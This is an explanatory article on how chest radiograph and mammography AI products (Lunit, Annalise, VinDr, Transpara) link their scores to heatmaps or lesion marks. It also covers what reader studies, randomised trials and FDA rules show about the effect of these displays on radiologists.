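Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest radiograph product from the South Korean company Lunit, marks findings directly. It reported pneumonia in 11 of 97 COVID-19 patients without pneumonia, and in eight of the 11 it had mistaken vessel markings for disease. *Deep-learning algorithms for the interpretation of chest radiographs* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) includes some of these heatmaps, which look much like Grad-CAM maps. But at least some versions of the product compute the map first and derive the score from it.

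### From pixels to a score

Yoo and colleagues describe how the software scores a radiograph. It adjusts the brightness and contrast using settings stored in the image file, then passes the image to a ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network with 34 layers. The network produces a coarse probability map with one channel for each of the ten findings the product detects, such as a nodule or a pneumothorax. Max pooling then takes the highest value in each channel as the score for that finding, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score and the mark both come from this map, so they cannot contradict each other.

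In the version tested by Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023) in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, the colours also show the confidence score, with red for high and blue for low. A weak finding therefore stays blue, whereas a typical Grad-CAM map is scaled to its own maximum and so has a red patch however low the score is.

### What "weakly supervised" means here

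Yoo and colleagues write that the map comes from "a weakly supervised object localization technique", in which a network learns to locate something from labels that do not give its location. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM are the best-known examples, so a reader who sees this phrase beside "heatmap" could easily assume that Lunit's map is one of them.

Lunit's network learned partly from image labels alone and partly from images on which radiologists had marked the disease. For an earlier version of the algorithm, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019) report in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm* that radiologists marked 12,696 of 35,613 abnormal radiographs (35.6%).

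For each finding, training combines the two kinds of label by minimising the sum of two losses, as Kim, Han and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effect of deep learning-based assistive technology use on chest radiograph interpretation*. The classification loss compares the image's label with the highest value in the map. The localisation loss compares every pixel of the map with the radiologist's annotation, and applies only to images that have one. Both use cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer.

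For example, the map for a radiograph with a nodule at the top left might be (0.10, 0.05; 0.05, 0.80). The highest value is 0.80, so the classification loss is −ln(0.80) = 0.22, even though the map puts the nodule in the wrong corner. The localisation loss, averaged over the four cells, is 1.00. Swapping the 0.10 and the 0.80 would leave the classification loss at 0.22 but reduce the localisation loss to 0.11. Training directly penalises the wrong location only on annotated images.

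Normal radiographs don't need annotations. If the finding is absent from the image, every cell should be close to zero, and repeatedly lowering the highest value eventually lowers all of them.

Lunit's map still closely resembles a class activation map. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* that version 2.5.7.4 produces its colour maps with filters one cell wide. Such a filter computes a weighted sum of the feature channels in each cell, as a class activation map does. The important difference is that training corrects Lunit's map directly wherever a radiologist has marked the disease.

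The two kinds of map are easy to confuse. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, the heatmaps are class activation maps from a ResNet-18 trained only on whether each image was abnormal. The caption says that peaks in the heatmap "indicate the prediction of abnormalities with high probabilities". That would fairly describe Lunit's map, but the values in a class activation map are not probabilities. One of the paper's examples, a normal chest with an abnormality score of 0.05, also has a heatmap.

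### The 15% threshold

Lunit's product would usually leave that normal chest unmarked, because by default it displays a mark only when the score is at least 15%. *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* describes the same rule for version 3.1.2, which drew a greyscale contour instead of a coloured map.

Published accounts give two reasons for this threshold. Yoo and colleagues report that it maximised the sum of sensitivity (96.6%) and specificity (94.1%) on internal test images. Kim and colleagues (2022) report that it gave 95% sensitivity in internal tests. The 2019 algorithm had a similar high-sensitivity threshold of 0.16 and a high-specificity threshold of 0.46.

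In the 2019 study, only two of 15 physicians noticed a faint nodule in one patient's right lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The algorithm located the nodule correctly and gave it a probability of 0.291. A threshold of 0.46 would have classed the radiograph as normal. With the algorithm's help, four more physicians reported the nodule, but nine still did not.

A low threshold also produces many marks that radiologists reject. At three South Korean health screening centres that used the product routinely, it flagged about 20% of 3,113 people, while the radiologists reported abnormalities in 11%. The radiologists saw the software's results before completing their reports and still reported more than half of the flagged radiographs as normal. The study had no CT reference to establish whether the software or the radiologists were correct. The median reading time was 19 seconds, compared with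 14 seconds for a different group of people screened before the centres adopted the software.

The same threshold can also perform differently on different equipment. Yoo and colleagues tested the software on radiographs from a US lung cancer screening trial. On digital radiographs, it detected nodules with 96.0% sensitivity and 93.2% specificity. On computed radiographs, which are made with an older technology that records the image on a removable plate, sensitivity was 77.8% and specificity was 78.8%.

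These figures depend only on whether the score exceeded 15, not on whether the mark was in the right place. In the screening data, 48 people were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Of these, 34 had a malignant nodule visible on the radiograph, three had another visible sign and 11 had none. The software flagged 36 of the 48, including 32 (94%) of those with visible nodules. Only three people had another visible sign, so at least one of the other four flagged had no sign of cancer that two radiologists could see when they reviewed the radiograph knowing the diagnosis. That flag counted as correct, but the mark may have been on something unrelated to the cancer.

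Jang and colleagues used a stricter rule. They counted a score above 15% as a correct detection of pneumonia only if a radiologist confirmed that the heatmap showed the right place.

### Versions in which the map produces the score

Several papers describe the product's network in different ways, partly because they cover different versions. Not every paper explains how the score relates to the map.

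The clearest accounts, by Yoo and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues (2021), describe different networks, but in both the score is the highest value in the map. Kim and colleagues' network has 120 convolutional layers arranged in dense blocks, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. These are followed by three parallel classifiers for nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax.

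The 2019 algorithm also used dense blocks, with one classifier for each of four diseases and a fifth for the presence of any of the four. It produced a probability map and an image-level probability, but the main paper does not say whether the algorithm computed one from the other.

Jang and colleagues describe a different order of steps, in which the software applies max pooling to the network's features and then passes the result to a connected layer that produces the score. The order of pooling and weighting affects the score with max pooling, though not with average pooling. For example, two feature channels might be (4, 0; 0, 0) and (0, 0; 0, 2), each with a weight of 1. Weighting and adding them first gives the map (4, 0; 0, 2), whose highest value is 4. Pooling first gives 4 and 2, which add up to 6, a value that appears nowhere on the map. If the software worked this way, its score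 did not come from any single place on the map. But the description may be imprecise, because the same passage refers to "each slice" of the radiograph, and a radiograph has no slices.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (Giuliani, Masci and colleagues, 2026) and *AI-Based CXR First Reading* both describe version 3 as a ResNet-34 with ten finding-specific channels in its final layer. This matches the network of Yoo and colleagues, who give no version number. Version 3 therefore probably also takes its score from the map, although neither paper states this.

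| Description | Version as reported | Network | Is the score the map's highest value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, 2019 | Earlier algorithm | Dense blocks, five classifiers | Not stated |
| Yoo and colleagues | Not given | ResNet-34, ten maps | Yes |
| Jang and colleagues | 2 | Pooled features, then a connected layer | Unclear |
| Kim and colleagues, 2021 | 4.7.2 | Dense blocks, three classifiers | Yes |
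| Kim and colleagues, 2022 | 2.5.7.4 | ResNet-34, one-cell filters | Not stated |
| Giuliani and colleagues | 3.1.1.0 | ResNet-34, ten channels | Not stated, but likely |

The map is an output overlay in all six versions, whether or not it produces the score. In the unclear cases, the mark may or may not show where the score came from.

### Three reader studies

In a 2021 simulation study by Kim and colleagues, seven emergency physicians read the radiographs of 388 patients from a South Korean emergency department, along with each patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. They gave an answer they could not change, then saw the same case with the heatmap and score and answered again. A radiologist had established the correct answers using same-day CT scans.

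Sensitivity rose from 62.0% to 68.9% and specificity from 88.3% to 91.4%. The physicians also decided what should happen to each patient, such as admission or discharge, and changed 126 of about 2,700 decisions after seeing the AI's results. The study measured how consistent these decisions were, not whether the changes were improvements. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from the physicians looking at each radiograph twice.

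The higher specificity suggests that physicians used low scores and unmarked images as well as the marked areas. An AI that only drew attention to suspicious areas would probably raise sensitivity more than specificity. Three-quarters of the normal radiographs scored below 9%, well under the threshold.

*COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) includes a case that shows this more directly. Eight of ten readers wrongly saw signs of pneumonia on a patient's radiograph. After the software gave a score of 13% and displayed no heatmap, only three still did. The other five must have responded to the low score, the absence of a mark or both. A CT scan showed that the patient instead had a blood clot in a lung artery, which the software is not designed to detect.

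That study included 172 patients, 80 of whom had COVID-19. Five thoracic radiologists and five physicians from other specialties read each radiograph, then saw the software's results and could revise their answers. With CT as the reference standard, the software alone had an AUROC of 0.790 for pneumonia. Seeing its results raised the other physicians' AUROC from 0.650 to 0.738, but barely changed that of the radiologists, who were already about as accurate as the software (0.784 before and 0.789 after).

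Giuliani and colleagues tested version 3.1.1.0 with two radiologists who had less than a year of experience. The radiologists read 500 radiographs unaided, then read them again with the software three months later.

| Reader | Sensitivity unaided | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity unaided | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 80.6% | 99.7% | 93.2% | 87.8% |
| Second radiologist | 82.9% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 89.5% |
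| Software alone | – | 96.9% | – | 63.9% |

The reported gains in sensitivity are probably larger than the true gains, because the senior radiologist who decided which findings were real used the same software. If the software marked a doubtful shadow and the senior radiologist accepted it, a junior radiologist who accepted the same mark would be counted as correct. An independent CT reference might have shown that both were wrong.

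The counts are also hard to reconcile with the percentages. The senior radiologist reported 600 findings and the first junior radiologist, with AI, reported 449, so the junior radiologist cannot have found 99.7% of the 600. The percentage may refer to whole radiographs, but the paper does not say so.

The fall in specificity is more convincing, because the shared software should have made the readers' false alarms look correct. Giuliani and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that the junior radiologists had accepted some of the software's false positives without critical review.

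### The number, the outline and the colour

All three studies compared reading without AI to reading with the score and the overlay together, so none of them shows how much readers would have gained from the score alone.

Hong and colleagues came closest to testing the parts of the display separately. Five trainee radiologists read 249 radiographs from emergency patients three times, at least a month apart, with a different display each time. The displays were an outline with the numerical score beside it, a coloured heatmap, and a combination of the two. The order of the displays varied at random between readers and radiographs.

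| Display | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Abnormalities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline and number | 68.2% | 75.2% | 63.9% |
| Coloured heatmap | 70.3% | 76.5% | 66.8% |
| Outline, number and heatmap | 71.5% | 77.0% | 67.5% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 77.8% | 81.4% |

Adding the heatmap to the outline and number raised sensitivity by 3.3 points (p = 0.007) and accuracy by 1.8 points (p = 0.037), while specificity stayed at about 89%. The heatmap added little information, because the outline already showed the location and the number gave the score. Hong and colleagues suggest that the heatmap helped by attracting attention. The readers rated the combined display highest overall but found it the most tiring.

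The heatmap condition is a rare test of an overlay without a number beside it. It does not separate the effect of showing a location from the effect of showing a prediction, because the colours represent the score. The trainees also read no radiographs unaided or with only a number, so the experiment compares ways of displaying a prediction and cannot measure the benefit of displaying one.

The choice of display matters less than whether readers accept the marks. The software found 81.4% of the abnormalities, but the trainees reported no more than 67.5% even with its marks. AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* reports a similar gap for a later version, which detected 82.5% of nodules by itself, while radiologists detected 56.7% without it and 62.9% with it. Rejecting marks also has benefits, since the trainees' specificity was much higher than the software's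 70.1%.

Display settings can vary between studies of the same product. AuntMinnie pictures several options, including a coloured heatmap, a greyscale contour, a single-colour map and a combined map. *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* describes software that outlined lesions or marked them in colour and showed a score. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, the 18 readers saw marks, finding names, heatmaps and percentages together.

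### Randomised trials and routine use

Two randomised trials tested version 2 of the product on patients as they arrived, and their results differed. Randomising patients avoids the problem of a second look, because each radiograph is read either with AI or without it.

Hwang, Goo and colleagues (2023), in *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, randomised 3,576 emergency patients with acute respiratory symptoms. Trainee radiologists on duty detected 67.2% of acute chest diseases with AI and 66.0% without it, with false-positive rates of 19.3% with AI and 18.5% without. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.49), so the trial found no benefit but does not rule out a moderate one.

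The other trial included 10,476 people at a health screening centre. Radiologists found lung nodules that needed follow-up in 0.59% of people with AI and 0.25% without it, according to RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023). With 5,238 people in each group, that is about 31 compared with 13. The rate of false referrals did not differ. RSNA does not name the software, but Diagnostic Imaging's *AI More Than Doubles the Sensitivity Rate for Lung-RADS Category 4 Nodules* identifies it as Lunit INSIGHT CXR 2.0.

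The different tasks may explain the different results. In screening, a radiologist looks for a small, rare nodule in someone who feels well. Such nodules are easy to miss, and they are one of the findings the software was built to detect. The emergency trial counted any acute chest disease that later appeared in the patient's medical record, and some of these diseases may not have been visible on a radiograph or among the software's targets. The screening result is good evidence that the product helps radiologists find nodules, but the trial measured detection, not survival. One nodule that a radiologist missed in the group without AI turned out to be inflammation rather than cancer.

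More recent prospective evidence on chest AI is less encouraging. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports a 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich, in which five radiologists read radiographs from 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial products. EMJ does not name the products, so it is unclear whether the results apply to Lunit's. None of the four consistently improved accuracy. Some radiologists did worse with some products on nodules and fluid around the lungs because of extra false positives. Three of the radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident.

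In routine use, Lunit's output can affect how soon a radiologist reports an image as well as how someone reads it. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a public clinic in Singapore that introduced the product in January 2025. Doctors there see the heatmap beside a table of findings. A radiologist reports the radiographs that the software classifies as abnormal the same day. If the software classifies a radiograph as normal, the radiologist's report arrives the next day, but the doctor can review the image and act before then.

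## Annalise and VinDr: an overlay from one network, a score from another

In Annalise CXR and VinDr-CXR, two chest radiograph systems, one network produces the score and another draws the mark. A radiologist who sees normal tissue at the mark therefore can't reject the score for that reason alone. In some versions of Lunit's product, the score is the highest value in the displayed map, so normal tissue at that point is a good reason to reject the score.

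### Annalise CXR's three networks

Annalise CXR comes from the Australian company Harrison.ai, which used to sell its radiology products under the Annalise name. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance of a Chest X-ray*, describe version 2.0 as three convolutional networks. An image projection network identifies the view, such as frontal or lateral. A classification network scores the examination for the software's 124 clinical findings. A segmentation network marks where findings are. The projection and classification networks use EfficientNet, a standard design. The segmentation network is a U-Net, the design Arun and colleagues used to localise pneumothorax, with an EfficientNet as its feature extractor.

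According to the Royal College of Radiologists' registry entry *Annalise Enterprise CXR*, the reader works at an ordinary workstation with the hospital's usual image viewer. The classification network produces the suspected findings, and the segmentation network produces any marked areas.

The classifier also gives one answer for all the images in an examination, whereas an outline applies to a single image. Tang and colleagues describe a patient whose first radiograph showed a feeding tube wrongly placed in the oesophagus and whose second showed its tip in the stomach, presumably after someone had advanced it. The software failed to flag the bad position, probably because of the second image. An outline on either radiograph could not have shown the reader which image determined the answer.

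### The Annalise reader study

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray*, had 20 radiologists read 2,568 cases with and without the software, three months apart. The team calculated an AUROC for each of 127 findings and averaged the scores, so a rare finding counted as much as a common one.

The radiologists' average AUROC rose from 0.713 without the software to 0.808 with it. Accuracy improved significantly for 102 findings and fell for none. The software alone reached 0.957, so the radiologists closed 0.095 of a 0.244 gap. They may have rejected many correct predictions, but the measure may also account for some of the remaining gap. A network gives finely graded scores, while people tend to use a few levels of confidence, which lowers their AUROC. A reader who answers only yes or no, with a sensitivity of 60% and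 a specificity of 90%, gets an AUROC of 0.75.

Harrison.ai's summary of the study lists only two conditions, reading with the model and reading without it, and does not describe the display, so we can't attribute any of the gain to the segmentation. Even if the study had included a condition with scores but no outlines, an AUROC for the presence of a finding might not have reflected the benefit of an outline, since a radiologist could be marked correct for reporting a nodule while looking at the wrong spot.

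### VinDr's classifier and lesion detector

VinDr-CXR is the name of both a Vietnamese system and the image collection its developers used to train it. Chapagai and colleagues took their Hanoi radiographs from the public part of that collection. In *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) ran the system at a provincial hospital that had supplied none of the training data.

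The system first uses a preliminary network to confirm that the image is a frontal chest radiograph of the right type. A classifier then estimates the probability that the radiograph is abnormal in any way. The image goes to a lesion detector only if that probability is above 0.5. The detector draws boxes and names the type of lesion in each.

The team compared the classifier's output with the radiologists' reports on 6,285 examinations, of which 1,756 were reported as abnormal and 4,529 as normal. Its sensitivity was 68.6% and its specificity 83.9%, so it failed to send about 550 abnormal radiographs to the detector and sent about 730 normal ones.

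Many of the missed radiographs showed fractured ribs or collarbones, which made up only 0.46% of the classifier's training examples. The detector scored above its mean on both. Its average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, was 0.381 for rib fractures and 0.459 for collarbone fractures, compared with a mean of 0.365 for all 17 types of lesion it covers. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.4. The detector might have found some of the missed fractures if the classifier had passed those radiographs on. Its average precision varied widely by type of lesion, from 0.860 for an enlarged heart to 0.185 for emphysema, and was 0.251 for nodules and masses.

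These figures come from the developers' own validation images. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the boxes at the hospital, because it is hard to extract a lesion's exact location from a written report. The hospital results therefore support only the classifier.

### What "why" can mean

Nguyen and colleagues write that the system can tell whether a radiograph is abnormal and also "why it is and where the abnormalities come from". This is reasonable as a statement about the patient. If the detector correctly boxes an area of pulmonary fibrosis, the radiograph is abnormal because the patient has fibrosis.

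The detector's boxes do not show why the classifier assigned its abnormality probabilities. If an engineer replaced the detector with one that drew boxes at random, every box would change but every probability would stay the same. The classifier may have responded to the fibrosis, to a different lesion or to something irrelevant, and the box would look the same in each case.

The detector runs only after the classifier returns a positive result, and it has no influence on that result. Because every box a reader sees accompanies a positive classification, readers can easily mistake the box for the reason behind it.

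### When the two networks disagree

A reader can treat the score and the outline as two imperfect tests for the same disease. Suppose 10% of patients have a pneumothorax. The classifier gives a high score to 90% of patients with a pneumothorax and 10% of those without, and the segmenter outlines something in 80% of patients with one and 5% of those without. If the two networks make their errors independently, the chance of disease is as follows.

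| Score | Outline | Chance of pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 94% |
| High | No | 17% |
| Low | Yes | 16% |
| Low | No | 0.3% |

When the two networks disagree, the chance of disease is higher than the 10% the reader started with, whichever network is positive. Disagreement is therefore a reason to look more closely, and a reader should not assume that the negative result cancels the positive one.

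Agreement between the two networks is probably less reassuring than the table suggests, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. VinDr's classifier and detector were trained on the same radiologists' annotations, and an image that causes an error in one may well cause an error in the other. If the segmenter in the example always matched the classifier's output, the chance of disease given a high score and an outline would be 50%, not 94%.

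Where the reader should look also depends on how the score and the overlay disagree. VinDr's classifier learned to flag any radiograph that radiologists had not labelled "No finding", but its detector covers only 17 of the 22 types of lesion they had boxed. A high score without a box may therefore reflect a finding that the detector cannot box, so the reader has to search the whole image. An outline beside a low score gives the reader a specific place to check, but VinDr never produces this combination because its detector does not run when the score is low.

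The two networks can also flag the same image for different reasons. A radiologist might see a box around a supposed nodule, recognise a blood vessel and dismiss the box. It would be a mistake to dismiss the abnormality score as well, because the classifier may have responded to fluid at the base of the other lung. It would also be a mistake to trust a score because the box beside it is convincing.

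False alarms are a particular concern with VinDr. About 38% of the radiographs that the classifier passed to the detector had normal reports, and the detector had been trained only on abnormal ones. If the detector tends to draw boxes on normal radiographs, those boxes will look like independent confirmation of the classifier's errors.

### A location the clinician can check

A radiologist could fairly object that none of this matters at the workstation, because the patient needs a diagnosis whether or not anyone can explain how a network reached its score. A box around a suspected pneumothorax shows the radiologist where to zoom in and look for the edge of the lung. If the edge is there, it doesn't matter to the patient whether a chest drain raised the score. The radiologist can check the box in seconds, but would still have to make the diagnosis after seeing even a faithful attribution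 map.

This argument is right for findings that a clinician can confirm by looking. It is a good reason to prefer a trained localiser to an attribution map, and to judge the localiser by how often its marks are correct and how much they help readers.

But the image does not always show whether a box is correct. Harrison.ai argued in a petition for exemption from some US premarket reviews that radiologists would readily notice changes in a device's performance by looking at the images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected this argument in April 2026, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It pointed out that a physician reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true mark from a false one without a biopsy. The dispute was about changes to devices rather than explanations, but the same limit applies to any box whose contents would look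 suspicious whether or not the mark is correct. Boxes also don't help radiologists find disease that the software has missed.

A hospital deciding how far to trust the scores needs to know what they depend on, and an outline from a separate network can mislead it. If the classifier relies on chest drains while the segmenter correctly outlines collapsed lungs, the display will look well founded until the classifier is used on patients who have no drain yet.

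Testing the scores in different groups of patients can reveal such a problem without a map. Tang and colleagues did this for tubes and catheters. Annalise's software detected their presence almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.99, but was less accurate at classifying their position (0.86 to 0.91). It did worse on catheters inserted through the arm than on other central lines. All ten badly positioned breathing tubes that it failed to flag were in patients who also had a feeding tube or an endoscope. Patients with breathing tubes often have feeding tubes as well, so this only hints that the second device caused the misses.

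### Marking and triage under US rules

Whether a US clinician sees an overlay depends partly on how the manufacturer has registered the software. On 22 January 2020, the FDA published separate rules for software that marks images and software that changes the order in which clinicians read them. The first, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), sets out section 892.2070 of the federal device regulations. The second, *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), sets out section 892.2080.

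| | Medical image analyzer (892.2070) | Triage and notification (892.2080) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Directs clinicians to parts of an image that may be abnormal | Alerts clinicians to urgent cases or helps set reading order |
| Marks a location | Yes | No |
| Main evidence required | Improved reader performance | Effective triage, such as faster review, and accuracy of the software alone |
| Excluded uses | Triage, recommending a diagnosis, replacing the radiologist | Removing cases from the reading queue |

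The image analyzer rule lists four uses: breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on radiographs and tooth decay on dental radiographs. Another category, section 892.2090, covers software that combines detection with diagnosis. All three sections were still in the regulations in July 2026, according to the contents list in eCFR's *Title 21*.

Under the triage rule, the software may not mark or highlight the original image, or otherwise direct clinicians to a particular spot in it. The FDA also lists the risk that clinicians might use triage results for diagnosis. A mark on the suspected lesion would encourage that use without the evidence about readers that the marking rule requires.

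FDA (2025) cleared a chest radiograph version of Annalise Enterprise as triage software for five findings: pneumothorax, tension pneumothorax (a dangerous form in which trapped air builds up pressure), fluid around the lungs, free air in the abdomen and compression fractures of the spine. When the software flags a suspected finding, it notifies the hospital's system, which can move the examination up the worklist. Under its indications for use, the device is "not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image".

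The evidence for this clearance also differs from the evidence in Seah and colleagues' study. Harrison.ai tested the software alone on 3,252 cases from four US hospital networks and reported AUROCs between 0.972 and 0.989. In a separate test of 303 positive cases, the software took an average of 42.3 seconds to process an examination and send the notification. The clearance summary includes no reader study. A product that marks suspicious regions needs different evidence. For Chest-CAD, which highlights such regions on chest radiographs, the manufacturer compared 24 readers with and without the software on 238 cases, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*.

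A cleared triage version is therefore not allowed to show an overlay that directs readers to a lesion, even if the same company's software can produce one. A triage alert can still include a picture. FDA (2026), in clearing Annalise software for triage of brain CT scans, describes two other companies' stroke products that send compressed preview images "for informational purposes only". Since the triage rule refers to the "original image", a manufacturer might argue that marking a preview is allowed. Annalise's indications rule this out because they exclude directing attention to parts of any image. Lunit's separate triage product has the same restriction.

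The restriction applies to the cleared product, not to the underlying networks. Harrison.ai could seek clearance for an overlay under one of the other categories, with evidence suited to that use. But a US hospital that buys the triage version cannot expect the gain that Seah and colleagues measured. The radiologists in that study used the software while interpreting each image, whereas triage software mainly affects which image a radiologist opens first.

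Harrison.ai's petition would have kept this distinction. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the company proposed letting a manufacturer with one clearance for detection or diagnosis software skip review for later products in any of those categories. To skip review for triage software, a manufacturer would have needed an earlier triage clearance.

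## Lesion marks in a randomised mammography screening trial

The US triage rule does not let software point to a lesion, but a Swedish trial used one product both to decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram and to mark suspicious areas on it. The trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard in European screening programmes. In the other group, radiologists used Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

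### What Transpara displays

The trial used version 1.7.0, which gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations get each score. It also marks suspicious calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and soft-tissue lesions, and gives each marked region a score from 1 to 98. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from the trial, a red circle around a mass with a regional score of 84. The mass was a 5 mm invasive cancer.

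The marks are output overlays from software trained on known cancer locations. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that ScreenPoint developed the software with more than 200,000 examinations, including more than 10,000 cancers with annotations based on biopsy results. Some annotations are on earlier mammograms, where the cancer was already visible but radiologists had missed it. Because the marks are output overlays, MASAI did not test attribution maps, unlike the smaller study in which Jungmann and colleagues showed radiologists occlusion heatmaps of breast lesions.

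*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* states that the highest regional score determines the examination score. In some versions of Lunit's chest product, the highest value in the map similarly determines the score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any region scoring 60 or more gives the examination a score of 10.

Radiologists in the trial could see the examination score from the start, in the worklist and on the image monitor. They first read the case with the marks hidden, then switched the marks on before making their decision. The software offered marks only for examinations scoring 8 to 10, to limit distraction and false alarms. This use is more cautious than the one described in the US filing. Innolitics, which summarises the filing, calls version 1.7.0 a concurrent reading aid, which readers use while they interpret the images.

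### More cancers from fewer readings

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening, before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that this rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result meets the trial's planned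 standard, that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but does not establish that AI lowers it.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but part of it comes from how the trial calculated sensitivity. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding these to the cancers found at screening gives a sensitivity of 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without.

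Two randomised groups of nearly equal size should have about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more. Some of the difference may be due to chance. The rest would be cancers that would otherwise have appeared later or never. Finding them raises measured sensitivity whether or not early treatment helps the women.

The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on this point. Radiologists found three low-grade in situ cancers (cancers that have not invaded the surrounding tissue) in each group, so AI did not increase detection of the kind most likely to be harmless. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 without AI to 100 with it.

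### Four changes at once

The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, and its radiologists also saw a risk score and marks on the image and received an extra instruction about whom to recall. Lång and colleagues' results for the first 80,000 women show how these differences overlapped. The table covers only the AI group and excludes 306 examinations that the software could not score.

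| Risk score | Examinations | Readers | Marks available | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 72.3 |

Removing the second reader should reduce both detection and false positives. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The loss in MASAI was probably smaller, because the examinations with one reader contained few cancers, but the other parts of the package still had to offset it before overall detection could rise.

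Lång and colleagues showed readers the score to influence them, writing that they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations that scored 10 and one in about 5,000 that scored 1 to 7. The team expected readers who knew the risk to recall more women from the high-scoring group and fewer from the low-scoring group.

A reader study gives some idea of how strong this effect can be. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, they detected 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. In routine screening years earlier, other radiologists reading the same mammograms had detected 61% and cleared 98%. Some of the difference may be due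 to the two groups being different radiologists with different background information. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the list and became more willing to recall women.

MASAI's radiologists were also told to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Among the first 80,000 women, the software placed 490 examinations in this category. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women and found cancer in 136, who accounted for more than half of the cancers found in the AI group. The score and the instruction might have led to many of these recalls even without marks on the image, and ordinary double reading would have found some of the cancers anyway.

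The marks were available for 23% of examinations in the AI group, and those examinations contained 238 of the 244 cancers found. The marks could therefore have helped with nearly every cancer, but the radiologist may already have seen the cancer before switching them on. The radiologist could have found the 5 mm cancer in Hernström and colleagues' example because of the mark, the score of 10 or their own search.

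Hernström and colleagues compare MASAI with two earlier prospective studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to one reader increased detection by only 4 to 5% over double reading. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from showing readers the scores and marks, or from different software, but the studies differed in too many ways to show whether either explanation is right.

Readers in the trial first looked at each case without marks, so recording a provisional decision at that point would have shown how often the marks changed it. The published results give only final decisions. A trial could also randomise whether marks appear on examinations scoring 8 to 10, while keeping the scores and the number of readers the same. In a trial of MASAI's size, each group would have about 165 cancers, enough to detect only a large effect.

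### Whether the marks fall on the cancer

The marks could plausibly help, because they are usually in the right place when the score is high. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) checked marks from the same version of Transpara on 126 cancers in the Norwegian screening programme. Radiologists had found all of these cancers at screening, and the software had scored them 10. The mark matched the cancer's location in all 126, and in 79% it did so in both standard views of the breast.

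Interval cancers are a harder test because radiologists had passed these mammograms as normal. Of 120 that scored 10, the software had marked the right place in 93 (78%), but it had done so in both views in only 26. The reviewers could see the marks and knew where each cancer had later appeared, which may have made them more likely to call a match.

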